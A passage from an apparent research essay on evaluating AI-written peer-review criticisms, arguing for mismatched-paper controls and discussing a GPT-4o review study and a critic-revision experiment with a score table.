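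PaperSound-23K also contains about 14,500 labelled criticisms by human referees. Measuring how often these criticisms transfer to other papers would show how generic ordinary reviewing is. Running the same test on PaperCritic trained without a coverage reward would help show whether that model became generic or only brief.

The closest published test compares whole reviews. In *Do Methods Support the Claims?*, Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan (2026) had GPT-4o review 20 ICLR papers by checking whether the methods sections supported the claims of novelty. They compared each paper's human reviews with GPT-4o's review of that paper and with its review of a different paper. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, was higher for the matching review in all 20 cases.

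That result shows that the reviews depended on the papers, but it doesn't show that the criticisms did. Two reviews of a translation paper will both mention translation, so they will be more like each other than like a review of an image-recognition paper, even if every criticism is a request for baselines. The mismatched reviews were of other papers in the collection, with no attempt to choose similar ones, which makes the test easier to pass.

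Ballakuraya and colleagues also measured cosine similarity within categories of criticism. The average was 0.63 for novelty, 0.51 for methodology, 0.47 for clarity and 0.42 for other issues. They compared these averages with a fixed threshold of 0.50 rather than with mismatched reviews. Any two comments about novelty may be fairly similar, so stock phrases could partly explain the high average for novelty. A comparison with mismatched reviews in each category would show how much of the similarity depends on the paper.

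Four scientists also rated how well the reviews captured the human referees' concerns, without knowing which reviews were mismatched. Their average rating was 3.29 out of 5, but the published results don't include separate ratings for the mismatched reviews. Those ratings would have been better evidence than text similarity, because a person can tell when a criticism mentions the right topic but has nothing to do with the paper's flaws.

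A mismatched test can also measure whether a criticism helps. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) studied writing tasks in which one model criticizes a draft and another revises it. The researchers kept the drafts and the revising model the same and changed only the criticism. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100 before revision.

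| Criticism given to the revising model | Improvement in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic | +1.01 |
| Written for a different draft | +0.55 |
| Written for this draft | +2.78 |

Generic criticism helped no more than asking for a revision, while criticism of the draft being revised helped almost three times as much. A judge that only looked for errors might have accepted both kinds, so measuring usefulness can reveal differences between criticisms that checking their validity would miss.

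For papers, this test would work best on faults that an author can fix by rewriting. A model could correct the conclusion about Finnish after reading the criticism of the table, but it couldn't run a missing comparison with random deletion. Even a request for an essential experiment would therefore appear useless unless the model could run it.
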